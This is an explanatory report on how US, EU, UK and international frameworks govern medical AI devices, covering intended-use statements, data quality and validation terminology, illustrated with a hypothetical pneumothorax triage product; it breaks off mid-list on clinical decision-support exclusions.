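# What regulatory and best-practice frameworks for medical AI require on intended use, data quality and reproducibility

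## Which documents apply to medical AI, and how binding each is

Medical AI is software that uses a model fitted to data, such as past X-rays or health records, to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. In most countries, a company that wants to sell such software must follow the same rules as a company that makes pacemakers or X-ray machines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces those rules. In the European Union, testing organisations called notified bodies check the riskier devices before they go on sale, and national authorities supervise the market.

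Regulators, standards bodies and professional societies have published dozens of documents on how to build, test and describe medical AI. Common topics are the software's intended use, the quality of its data and the reproducibility of its results. A company must comply with some of these documents to sell its product lawfully. Others are advisory, and some matter only to people who write research papers.

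The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical example. A company has written software that flags suspected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those images first.

### When software is a medical device

Whether medical device law applies to software depends on its intended use (in EU terms, its intended purpose), which is what the manufacturer says it is for in its labelling, instructions and claims. Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has a similar definition that explicitly includes software and adds prediction and prognosis. A neural network sold to find collapsed lungs on X-rays is a device under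 both definitions, but the same network would probably not be one if it were sold to sort X-rays by body part for filing.

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. The definition still covers software that analyses medical images, so it covers the pneumothorax product.

The US vocabulary for AI products comes from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies applying to sell them. An AI-enabled device has at least one function that uses an AI model to achieve its medical purpose. The model is the mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction. In the example, the model is the network that gives each X-ray a score. The device also includes the threshold above which a score raises a flag, the connection to the hospital's image archive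 and the worklist on the radiologist's screen. A device can fail even when its model is good, for instance if the flag arrives after the radiologist has read the image.

### Law, guidance, standards and reporting guidelines

A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it by keeping a product off the market, ordering a recall or imposing a fine. US device law consists of the statute and the regulations the FDA issues under it. An EU regulation applies in every member state without national legislation.

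Guidance is a regulator's account of how a company can satisfy the law. In FDA guidances, the word "should" means that something is "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. A draft guidance has even less standing, since the FDA circulates it for comment only and marks every page "Not for Implementation". In practice, guidance carries more weight than its legal status suggests, because the agency that wrote it also decides on the application. A company that departs from it has to persuade the reviewer that its own method is as good.

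Technical standards are specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, ISO 14971 risk management, and ISO 13485 quality management. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law makes it compulsory. For example, US makers have had to follow ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026, when the FDA's quality regulation, 21 CFR part 820, incorporated it. Following a voluntary standard can make it easier to show that a product meets legal requirements. The FDA keeps a database of standards it recognises, and a company can declare conformity with one of them in its application. The EU goes further with "harmonised" standards, whose references the European Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows one, authorities assume that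 the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

A reporting guideline is a consensus checklist of what a research paper must state. It sets no level of performance, so a paper can satisfy every item while describing a poor device. The main ones for medical AI are CONSORT-AI (2020) for randomised trials, TRIPOD+AI (2024) for prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM (2020, updated in 2024) for AI in medical imaging. Journal editors can enforce them by refusing a manuscript submitted without the completed checklist. None of them applies to the pneumothorax company unless it publishes a study.

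### What binds the pneumothorax software in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 892.2080) places software that triages radiology images in class II, the middle class. The manufacturer therefore files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. According to the FDA, an AI-enabled device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI if, among other conditions, the two share an intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

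The entry for triage software also includes "special controls", conditions that every product of this type must meet. The company must describe its algorithm and test protocol, and show that the device provides effective triage. It must also test enough cases from important subgroups of patients and images to show how the device performs in each. These duties are binding regardless of what happens to the 2025 draft. The regulation doesn't specify how many cases are enough, so this remains a matter of judgement.

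Like any device maker, the company must also run a quality system under part 820 and report deaths and serious injuries to which its device may have contributed.

Beyond these, the company can choose to organise its application along the lines of the 2025 draft. It can also choose to propose a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes, with their tests, that the FDA authorises in advance. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it keeps to the plan's terms. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) lists a version of the agency's guidance on such plans dated 4 December 2024 and a final version dated 18 August 2025.

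The FDA issued its draft AI guidance on 7 January 2025, allowed 90 days for comments, and had not published a final version by the end of fiscal year 2026. Each year, the agency's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) lists the guidances it hopes to publish. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places the final AI guidance on the B-list, for documents that the centre will publish "as resources permit", rather than on the A-list of priorities.

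The January 2025 AI guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026, but it had risen in priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the priorities the FDA published on 1 October put finalising it among the agency's top aims for the next 12 months. The list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI, on which the FDA had released a discussion paper in August (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The list is a plan and sets no deadline that a company could enforce, so an applicant should check for a final version of the January 2025 guidance shortly before filing.

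### What binds it in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An undetected pneumothorax can kill, so the company and its notified body may well disagree about the class. There is less room for disagreement about procedure, because every class from IIa upwards involves a notified body. The company must compile technical documentation, carry out a clinical evaluation and meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.

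The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second set of requirements. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A medical device falls into that group if it is an AI system or has one as a safety component, and if device law also requires a third party to assess it. The pneumothorax software meets these conditions, so its maker will have duties including risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

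Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. For AI systems that are high-risk because of their field of use and are not regulated products, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Older commentary can be out of date. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), for example, describes the postponement as a provisional political agreement that was not yet binding.

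A company that lawfully sells one copy of its software before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. If it makes a significant change to the design after that date, all of those duties apply, including the conformity assessment. The amending regulation's recital gives no test for what makes a change significant, so a company that wants to retrain its model every year can't tell from the recital whether retraining would end the exemption. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if this exemption would otherwise cover them. A company that sells to state hospitals would need advice on whether its customers count as public authorities.

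A smaller duty, in force since 2 February 2025, requires companies that supply or use AI systems to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. Under the 2026 wording, they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee that any individual employee reaches a given level.

The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation overlap, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. The data governance duties are among those it could limit. The company is unlikely to face two separate inspections in the meantime. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, writes in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that a single integrated procedure will cover both laws.

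A reform of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, may supersede all of this. It aims to reduce regulatory burdens on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the list of product laws that the Act works alongside. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, products in Section B are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless a further Commission act applies specific ones to them. Team-NB expects less to change because, in its view, the same requirements would move into the device regulations.

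The law firm's reading is closer to the wording of the AI Act, which applies only a handful of its articles directly to Section B products. If medical devices moved to Section B, whether the remaining requirements applied through device law would depend on what the Commission adopted. When the 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B, lawmakers required the Commission to carry over the main requirements by August 2028. Team-NB's expectation would be equally well supported only if lawmakers set a comparable obligation for medical devices.

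The reform is still some way from adoption. Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's text. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations that are paid to carry out independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the full Parliament aims to settle its position in early 2027. It must then agree a text with the Council. Until that happens, 2 August 2028 is the date to plan for.

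### Documents from other countries and international bodies

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators that writes common documents. These have no legal force of their own, and each member decides what to adopt. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, usually known as N88, is a final document dated 27 January 2025 and contains ten principles. Another IMDRF document on AI, N93, came out as a draft in April 2026. An IMDRF draft has no standing until the forum's management committee approves a final text, so anyone who wants to rely on N93 should check whether that has happened.

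In the United Kingdom, the binding text is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) added guidance in 2023 on how to write an intended purpose for software. Health Canada published premarket guidance for machine learning-enabled devices in 2025, and in 2019 Japan's health ministry issued evaluation criteria for AI that supports image diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* in 2023, mainly to help governments still developing their own rules. The pneumothorax company needs the national documents only if it sells in those countries, and should check for later editions before filing there.

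| Document | Issuer | Date | Status | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; 21 CFR 892.2080 and part 820 | US Congress; FDA | Various | In force | Device makers | Binding |
| AI-enabled device software functions | FDA | 7 Jan 2025 | Draft as of 1 Oct 2026; final version a priority for fiscal 2027 | Applicants to the FDA | Recommendation, once final |
| Predetermined change control plans for AI | FDA | 18 Aug 2025 | Final | Applicants to the FDA | Recommendation |
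| Medical Device Regulation 2017/745; its sister law on laboratory tests, 2017/746 | EU | 2017 | In force; reform pending | Device makers | Binding |
| AI Act 2024/1689, as amended by 2026/1744 | EU | 2024; amended July 2026 | In force; high-risk duties for devices from 2 Aug 2028 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Binding |
| N88, good machine learning practice | IMDRF | 27 Jan 2025 | Final | Regulators, standards bodies, makers | None by itself |
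| N93 | IMDRF | Apr 2026 | Issued as a draft | Regulators, makers | None |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | UK | 2002, since amended | In force | Device makers | Binding |
| Guidance on intended purpose for software | MHRA | 2023 | Published | Device makers | Recommendation |
| Premarket guidance, machine learning-enabled devices | Health Canada | 2025 | Published | Applicants in Canada | Recommendation |
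| Evaluation criteria for AI image diagnosis | Japanese health ministry | 2019 | Published | Applicants and reviewers | Recommendation |
| *Regulatory considerations on AI for health* | WHO | 2023 | Published | Governments, regulators, developers | None |
| IEC 62304, ISO 14971 | IEC; ISO | 2006; 2019 | Published | Device makers | Voluntary; eases proof of compliance |
| CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, CLAIM | Research groups | 2020–2025 | Published | Authors of studies | Through journals only |

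### The ten principles of good machine learning practice

N88 grew out of a shorter text that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued together in October 2021, also with ten principles. The 2025 version is the nearest thing to a shared international position on medical AI. In outline, and with a note in brackets wherever a principle concerns intended use, data or testing, IMDRF asks for the following:

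1. Developers understand the intended use, including the device's place in clinical work, and draw on several disciplines throughout the product's life (intended use).
2. They follow sound software engineering, security and risk management, assure the quality of their data and keep records of their decisions (data).
3. The data for training, testing and monitoring represent the intended patients, setting and inputs, in a sample of adequate size (data, testing).
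4. Training data and test data are independent of each other, with attention to shared patients, sites and methods of acquisition (data, testing).
5. The reference standard, meaning the best available determination of the correct answer for each case, is fit for purpose, and developers document why they chose it (data, testing).
6. The model suits both the available data and the intended use, and clinical benefits and risks determine the performance goals (intended use, testing).
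7. Assessment covers the clinician and the device working together, including the danger that the clinician relies on the device too much (testing).
8. Statistically sound tests show how the device performs under clinically relevant conditions (testing).
9. Users receive clear information on matters such as the intended use, performance in subgroups, the data and known limitations (intended use, data).
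10. Makers monitor the device after release and control the risks of retraining it.

Some of the changes since 2021 bear directly on these subjects. The heading of the first principle, which used to concern multidisciplinary expertise, now opens with the intended use. The fourth principle now says that the extent of external validation (tests on data from sites or periods not used in development) should be proportionate to risk. The heading of the fifth changed from "best available methods" in 2021 to "fit-for-purpose" in 2025. This arguably loosened the principle, because a reviewer can ask whether a better method was available, whereas fitness for purpose depends on an argument that the maker supplies.

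None of the ten principles contains a number. The phrases "adequate size", "appropriately independent" and "proportionate to risk" all leave others to set the threshold. A reviewer of the pneumothorax file can still check a few points, such as whether any patient identifier appears in both the training and the test data, whether the file contains a written reason for the choice of reference standard, and whether the instructions report performance by subgroup. The principles give the least guidance on reproducibility, which appears only once, in the second principle's list of qualities that good design processes should ensure, with no definition or test.

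IMDRF's N88 principles are broad partly because they are meant for standards organisations, regulators and other collaborative bodies, which are supposed to make them more exact. IMDRF describes the principles as "a call to action" to these bodies. A manufacturer that claims to "comply with N88" is therefore claiming fairly little.

### Two meanings of "validation"

AI developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data. They use the tuning data to compare versions of the model and to choose settings, such as the score above which the model flags an X-ray. They use the test data to measure how well the finished product performs, ideally only once.

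Developers commonly call the middle part of the data the "validation set". The term comes from statistics, where validating a model means checking its fit on cases held back from the fitting. Device regulators use "validation" to mean objective evidence that the finished device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. Validation in this sense comes at the end, after developers have chosen the final version.

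Confusion over the word "validation" can make a product look more accurate than it is. Suppose the pneumothorax company trains 20 versions of its model, each of which would detect 85% of collapsed lungs, and tests them all on a tuning set with 200 cases of pneumothorax. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 2.5 percentage points either way (one standard error). If the versions erred independently, the best of the 20 would on average score close to 90%. The developer could then honestly report "90% sensitivity on the validation set", and a regulator who took "validation" in its regulatory sense would overestimate the device's sensitivity by about five points. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the overestimate would be smaller, but the reported figure would still tend to be too high.

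EU law uses "validation" in both senses. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker documents the validation of its finished software. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before the product goes on sale. From August 2028, the pneumothorax company may have to use "validation" in both senses in a single technical file. IMDRF's N88 does not resolve the ambiguity, since its fourth principle separates training data from test data but does not mention tuning data. The safest course for the company is to use "tuning data" for the data used between training and testing, note once that the AI Act calls this validation data, and keep "validation" for evidence about the finished device.

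## Writing the intended-use statement

In the intended-use statement, the manufacturer specifies what a device is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. A reviewer can't judge the validation evidence without this information. The statement is often only a paragraph long, but the test data, study design and advertising all have to match it.

### Intended use, intended purpose and indications for use

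The general US definition of intended use, in 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A company therefore can't narrow its intended use by wording alone. If the pneumothorax software outlined the collapsed lung, the company would struggle to argue that the software only sorts images.

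US rules also use a narrower term, indications for use, which covers the disease or condition a device addresses and its intended patients. In its 2014 guidance on 510(k) applications, the FDA defines intended use as the device's general purpose or function, which includes the indications. For general tools, the two are the same. The FDA calls the indications of a scalpel for cutting tissue "tool type" because they are not tied to a disease or patient group, whereas a scalpel for removing one kind of cancer cell has specific indications.

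A 510(k) applicant must show that a new device has the same intended use as an earlier one, but the indications need not be identical. The FDA treats a changed indication as a new intended use only if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Its guidance gives the example of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation. The treatment requires a long, maze-like pattern of burns, which brings new risks, and the maker would have to show that patients get better. The FDA therefore considers this a new intended use and requires a more demanding type of application.

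New intended uses accounted for only about 10% of the decisions in which the FDA found a device not substantially equivalent. But the agency says several changes deserve particular attention, including a move from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children, or from hospital to home. If the pneumothorax company later wants to cover children, it should expect the FDA to ask whether the intended use has changed.

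The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose as the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition adds "the specific context and conditions of use" and also includes what the company writes in its technical documentation. From August 2028, the pneumothorax company will need one text that fits both definitions, and it should use it word for word in every document.

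In the UK, the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) treats intended purpose and intended use as interchangeable. It defines indications for use as the clinical condition alone, whereas the US definition also includes the patient population. A company that sells in both countries should check its "indications" section against the local definition before copying it from one file to the other.

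### What a full statement contains

A full statement covers the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users and their qualifications, the setting, the inputs and compatible equipment, the output, the place in the workflow, the degree of automation, and the exclusions.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, is the closest thing to an international model. It lists most of these elements and includes a sample paragraph with blanks for the manufacturer to fill in. IMDRF warns that N81 is not a checklist and that some elements will not apply to every product. It also allows manufacturers to move a long list of contraindications (patients or situations for which the device should not be used) from the statement to another part of the labelling.

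The software's place in the workflow covers what happens before and after it produces its output, and whether that output adds to current practice or replaces part of it. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different contexts of use as different devices.

The degree of automation is harder to describe. IMDRF distinguishes four levels:

- Autonomous output affects the patient's care without any action by a user.
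- Conditionally autonomous output does so only for certain results, for example when software files normal images by itself and sends abnormal ones to a doctor.
- Supervised output takes effect without anyone's approval, but a user oversees it and can step in.
- Non-autonomous output is information that a user considers when making a decision.

The pneumothorax software fits two of these levels. Its flag is non-autonomous as a hint about the diagnosis, because the radiologist decides whether the lung has collapsed. But the flag also moves images up the worklist before anyone approves the change, which makes it supervised as a decision about reading order. An intended-use statement that called the product only "non-autonomous" would leave out this reordering, which is its main effect.

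The company should also avoid presenting the flag as purely logistical, because IMDRF counts a "suspicion" of disease as a clinical interpretation. IMDRF reserves the term "workflow recommendation" for intermediate steps such as the choice of imaging technique.

### Comparing the documents element by element

The table below shows where seven sets of rules and recommendations require or recommend each element, either in the statement itself or in accompanying material. "Triage rule" means 21 CFR 892.2080, the US regulation for software that prioritises radiology images, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw. The draft N93 is IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). "Partly" means that the document requires or recommends something related but does not name the element.

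| Element | US rules | 2025 US draft guidance | EU device regulation | EU AI Act | N81 | N93 (draft) | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as for any AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients | Where appropriate; triage rule: in detail | Partly, through subgroup results | Yes | Partly, through group results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
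| Users and qualifications | Triage rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting | No | Yes | Partly, special facilities | Partly, "context" | Yes | In planning | Partly, care pathway |
| Inputs and compatible equipment | Triage rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inputs | Yes | Partly, inputs |
| Output | Triage rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the workflow | Partly, triage rule | Yes | No | Partly, "context" | Yes | In planning | Yes |
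| Degree of automation | Triage rule sets limits | Yes | No | Partly, human oversight | In the longer description | Partly | Partly |
| Exclusions | Triage rule: limitations | Limitations | Contraindications | Partly, foreseeable misuse | Contraindications | Limitations | No |

The general US rules require little. According to the eCFR, a 510(k) summary must state the intended use and describe the diseases or conditions in general terms, with the patient population "where appropriate". The triage rule is much more specific, so a reviewer can check the company's file against each requirement. The labelling must describe the patients, the users and their training, the compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and the situations in which the device may fail.

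The FDA's 2025 draft adds the setting and the workflow, including the degree of automation compared with the current standard of care. In the draft, users include the clinicians who read the output, the people who install and maintain the device, and the administrators who decide how to deploy it. The draft's list for the device description has no separate entry for the disease or the patients. The list supplements other FDA recommendations, so an applicant who used it alone would write an incomplete statement.

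TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, covers the target population, the model's intended purpose within the care pathway and its intended users. It has no item for exclusions from use, and the setting it covers is mainly that of the study. The company can therefore use a published paper that satisfies TRIPOD+AI as a starting point for its intended-use statement, but will have to complete the statement itself.

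The most surprising gap is that neither the triage rule nor the EU's device regulation lists the setting as a separate item, although the setting strongly affects how far a user can trust a flag.

### From a weak statement to a full one

A company might describe the pneumothorax product like this:

> The software assists in the interpretation of chest X-rays.

The sentence is true of almost any chest X-ray software. A full statement could read as follows:

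> The software prioritises chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax. It is for patients aged 18 or over who have a chest X-ray in a hospital emergency department for any reason. Its users are radiologists who are qualified to report chest X-rays and have completed the manufacturer's training. The software analyses frontal X-rays from the imaging systems listed in the instructions and labels each one "flagged", "not flagged" or "not analysed". A flag alerts the radiologist on duty and moves the examination up the worklist without prior approval. The radiologist can reverse the move. The software does not mark any part of the image or remove any examination from the worklist, and hospitals cannot change its threshold. The radiologist interprets every examination in full, because an image without a flag can still show a pneumothorax. The software is not for patients who already have a chest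 drain, for follow-up of a known pneumothorax, or for departments where no radiologist is on duty.

The most important change is from "interpretation" to "prioritises". Under the triage rule, the software helps clinicians decide which images to read first. It may not direct them to a location in the image or take cases out of the queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every case. The eCFR has separate entries for software that helps with interpretation, such as a "medical image analyzer" or software that combines detection and diagnosis. With the weak statement, the company could prepare tests for the wrong type of device.

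Naming pneumothorax limits what the company has to prove. A chest X-ray can also show pneumonia, fluid, broken ribs or a tumour, and the weak statement covers them all. If the company later added modules for these, it would need evidence for each. The MHRA gives the example of a product that groups separate risk predictions, such as sepsis and cardiac arrest, under the heading of patient triage. It concludes that evidence for only some of the modules would not be enough.

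The words "adults aged 18 or over" exclude newborns and older children, whose X-rays look different. When a manufacturer does not fully specify the population, the MHRA assumes the largest possible one unless there is evidence to the contrary. Without an age limit, the company would therefore have to show that the product is safe and effective even in premature babies. The phrase "for any reason" broadens the population, so testing must include patients who came in with a cough or a broken hip as well as those with chest pain.

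The statement limits use to radiologists because other doctors might use the flag differently. An emergency doctor who reads X-rays alone at night might treat it as a diagnosis and act on it. IMDRF suggests that manufacturers ask whether their software allows people to perform a task they would not otherwise perform. If the pneumothorax company wants emergency doctors as users, it should name them in the statement and test the product with them.

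Specifying the equipment and result labels in the statement helps prevent errors caused by technical problems. A model that works on images from a fixed X-ray unit may do worse on images from a portable one, so the FDA asks in its draft for a list of compatible devices and acquisition protocols. The label "not analysed" prevents a radiologist from mistaking a failed transfer for a negative result.

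A fixed threshold keeps the product close to the version the company tested. A lower threshold would catch more collapsed lungs but raise more false alarms. If hospitals could change the threshold, the FDA's draft would have the company describe who may do so, how users can tell which setting is active, and how the device performs at each predefined setting.

The statement excludes patients with a chest drain because their doctors have usually already found the problem, so a flag would add little. Including many such patients in a test could also make the software look more useful than it is. The last exclusion follows from the software's purpose, since moving an image up a worklist does not help if nobody is there to read it.

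The full statement contains no performance figures. The MHRA's own example, written for fictional eye-scanning software, gives a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%. Such figures make a claim easy to test, but on their own they omit the statistical uncertainty and the patients they were measured in. They are better placed in a separate part of the labelling, with confidence intervals, as the US triage rule requires.

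The MHRA's example is incomplete in other ways, so even a regulator's model text needs checking against a list of elements. The example names the users, the age range, the type of diabetes and the scanners, but not where the optometrists work or what they should do with the result. It also does not expressly exclude people with type 1 diabetes, although the MHRA recommends doing so a few lines earlier.

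### Why the statement must name the setting

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test leaves unflagged. Neither tells a radiologist how likely it is that a given flag is correct. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

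positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the pneumothorax software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. One hospital runs it on all adult chest X-rays from the emergency department, 2% of which show a pneumothorax. Another runs it only on X-rays of patients who have just had a lung biopsy, which can puncture the lung, and 20% of these X-rays show a pneumothorax. These prevalences are illustrative.

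| For every 1,000 X-rays | Emergency department (2%) | After biopsy (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a pneumothorax | 20 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 180 |
| False flags | 49 | 40 |
| All flags | 67 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 82% |
| Missed cases among unflagged images | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |

The same software's flags are correct roughly one time in four in the emergency department and four times in five after biopsies. But an unflagged image is also about 12 times as likely to contain a pneumothorax after a biopsy as in the emergency department.

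The setting also affects how much a flag helps. The software would flag about two images in a queue of 30 from the emergency department, and six or seven in a queue of 30 taken after biopsies. The more images it flags, the longer a flagged patient may wait behind other flagged patients.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what people do with the flag. It may well be good enough for triage, because a false flag only briefly delays the other patients in the queue. If doctors inserted a chest drain based on the flag alone, 49 of every 67 drains would be unnecessary. The intended-use statement therefore has to give both the setting and how the output will be used.

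The calculation also shows how a predictive value from a test set can mislead. Pneumothorax is uncommon, so a company may build a test set in which half of the images show one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 95% of flags in that test would be correct. A hospital that read this figure in a brochure would find that far fewer of its own flags were correct. The FDA's draft lists predictive values as examples of performance measures for labelling. A company that reports them should state the prevalence they assume.

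Sensitivity and specificity can also change between settings. A large pneumothorax is easier to see than a small one, and seriously injured patients often have their X-rays taken lying down, which makes a pneumothorax harder to spot. So the company can't just adjust its results from one setting for the prevalence in another.

### How the statement determines the tests and the claims

Once the statement is complete, the company can work out what to compare its product with. A product that changes the reading order needs a comparison with the usual order. The main measure is how long a radiologist takes to open an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax, with and without the software. The triage rule gives improved time to review as an example of effective triage. The company must also report how the software performs without a radiologist.

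The choice of studies would change with the wording. To support "assists in the interpretation", the company would compare radiologists' accuracy with and without the software, with time to review as a secondary measure. If the software removed normal images so that nobody read them, the company would have to compare the software's errors with those of the radiologists it replaced. That product would also fall outside the triage rule.

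It is less clear whether a triage product needs a study of radiologists' accuracy. The study may be unnecessary because the radiologist reads every image in full and the flag changes only the order. But a radiologist may look harder for a pneumothorax after seeing a flag and less carefully without one. In its draft N93, IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider testing the clinician and the AI together when a device supports or influences clinical decisions. It also warns that over-reliance may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use.

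The second argument is stronger if the flag stays visible while the radiologist reads. The company could hide the flag during the read, which would reduce its influence on the diagnosis, or leave it visible and measure the effect. Either way, the intended-use statement or the device description should make clear what the radiologist sees.

The draft N93 also advises manufacturers to choose their measures and acceptance thresholds during planning, since these can affect which data they collect. For the pneumothorax product, this could mean deciding in advance how much faster the review must be and how many missed cases are tolerable. IMDRF gives no figures but lists factors to consider, such as the seriousness of the condition, the chance that a later step will catch an error and the autonomy of the output.

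A mismatch between the statement and the evidence can delay authorisation. The MHRA describes an invented product that helps general practitioners find suspected gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. Its statement covers adults aged 18 to 70, but the data come from specialist radiographers at one centre, who used one type of scanner. More than 80% of the patients are women, and the ages range from 43 to 79. The manufacturer has to study the product with general practitioners and limit the statement to patients aged 45 to 75, and authorisation is delayed by two years.

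The statement also limits advertising claims. The pneumothorax company could claim that its software shortens the time to review if its study showed this. It could not claim that radiologists miss fewer collapsed lungs, because the study did not measure that. It also could not claim that patients survive more often. The MHRA advises manufacturers to ask whether they could test each claim with clinical evidence. Promotional material forms part of the intended use under both US and EU law, so a careless slogan can change what the company has to prove.

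### How narrow the population should be

None of these documents gives a rule for how broadly to define the population, so the manufacturer has to decide. The MHRA comes closest, advising that greater specificity is generally simpler and safer when a manufacturer is in doubt. It also expects the manufacturer to weigh benefits and risks when deciding whether to divide the population into smaller groups, and to record the reasoning.

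In the MHRA's gall bladder example, the manufacturer narrows the age range to match its data but does not limit the product to women, although men make up less than a fifth of the patients. There may be a good reason to treat age and sex differently, for instance if the disease looks the same on ultrasound in both sexes, but the MHRA doesn't give one.

An intended-use statement can also be too narrow. If the pneumothorax company excluded patients over 85 because it had tested none, emergency departments would have to switch the software off for some of the patients they see every day, or ignore the statement. The company would do better to identify which differences between patients could plausibly change the software's performance, and to test those groups. It can then exclude the groups in which the software performs poorly or for which there is too little evidence.

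A manufacturer can start with a narrow intended-use statement and expand it later. Under the 510(k) rules in the eCFR, an application for a new or different indication must include data showing that the manufacturer has considered the effects on safety and effectiveness. Extending the indication from adults to children might also raise the question of whether the intended use is new.

### How to describe reliance on the output

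Manufacturers often write that software "aids", "assists" or "supports" a clinician. Clinicians can't tell from these words how much weight to give the output. IMDRF's four levels of automation are more precise, but manufacturers may use other terms under N81, and "non-autonomous" covers both a hint that a radiologist may ignore and a warning that few would overrule. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain what the output means and how to use it, but doesn't prescribe wording.

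The company can avoid part of the problem by describing actions instead of degrees of trust. "The radiologist interprets every examination in full" is more useful than "the software is an aid", because a tester can observe whether radiologists follow it. The company could also state what nobody should do based on a flag alone, such as inserting a chest drain. Before release, it can ask radiologists to read the statement and say what they would do with a flagged and an unflagged image. If their answers differ from the intended use, it should change the wording or the screen design and test again.

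## When software is used for more than its stated purpose

Medical device law relies heavily on what the manufacturer says its product does. A company that says its software diagnoses a disease must show that it does so safely, while one that says its software gives general information may have to show nothing, even if people use the two products in the same way. Companies therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible.

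The problem also affects products that regulators have authorised. An emergency doctor might insert a chest drain because software flagged a pneumothorax, although the company's intended-use statement limits use to radiologists. US law generally lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for other purposes. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a company's knowledge of such use does not by itself show that the company intends it.

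Regulators find it harder to infer intent from a product's design and advertising when the product has many uses, or when the law exempts it because of what its maker intends.

### Decision support for clinicians

Hospitals use many programs that advise clinicians, from drug-interaction alerts to tools that suggest diagnoses. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes such a program from the definition of a device if its maker intends all of the following:

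1. The program does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
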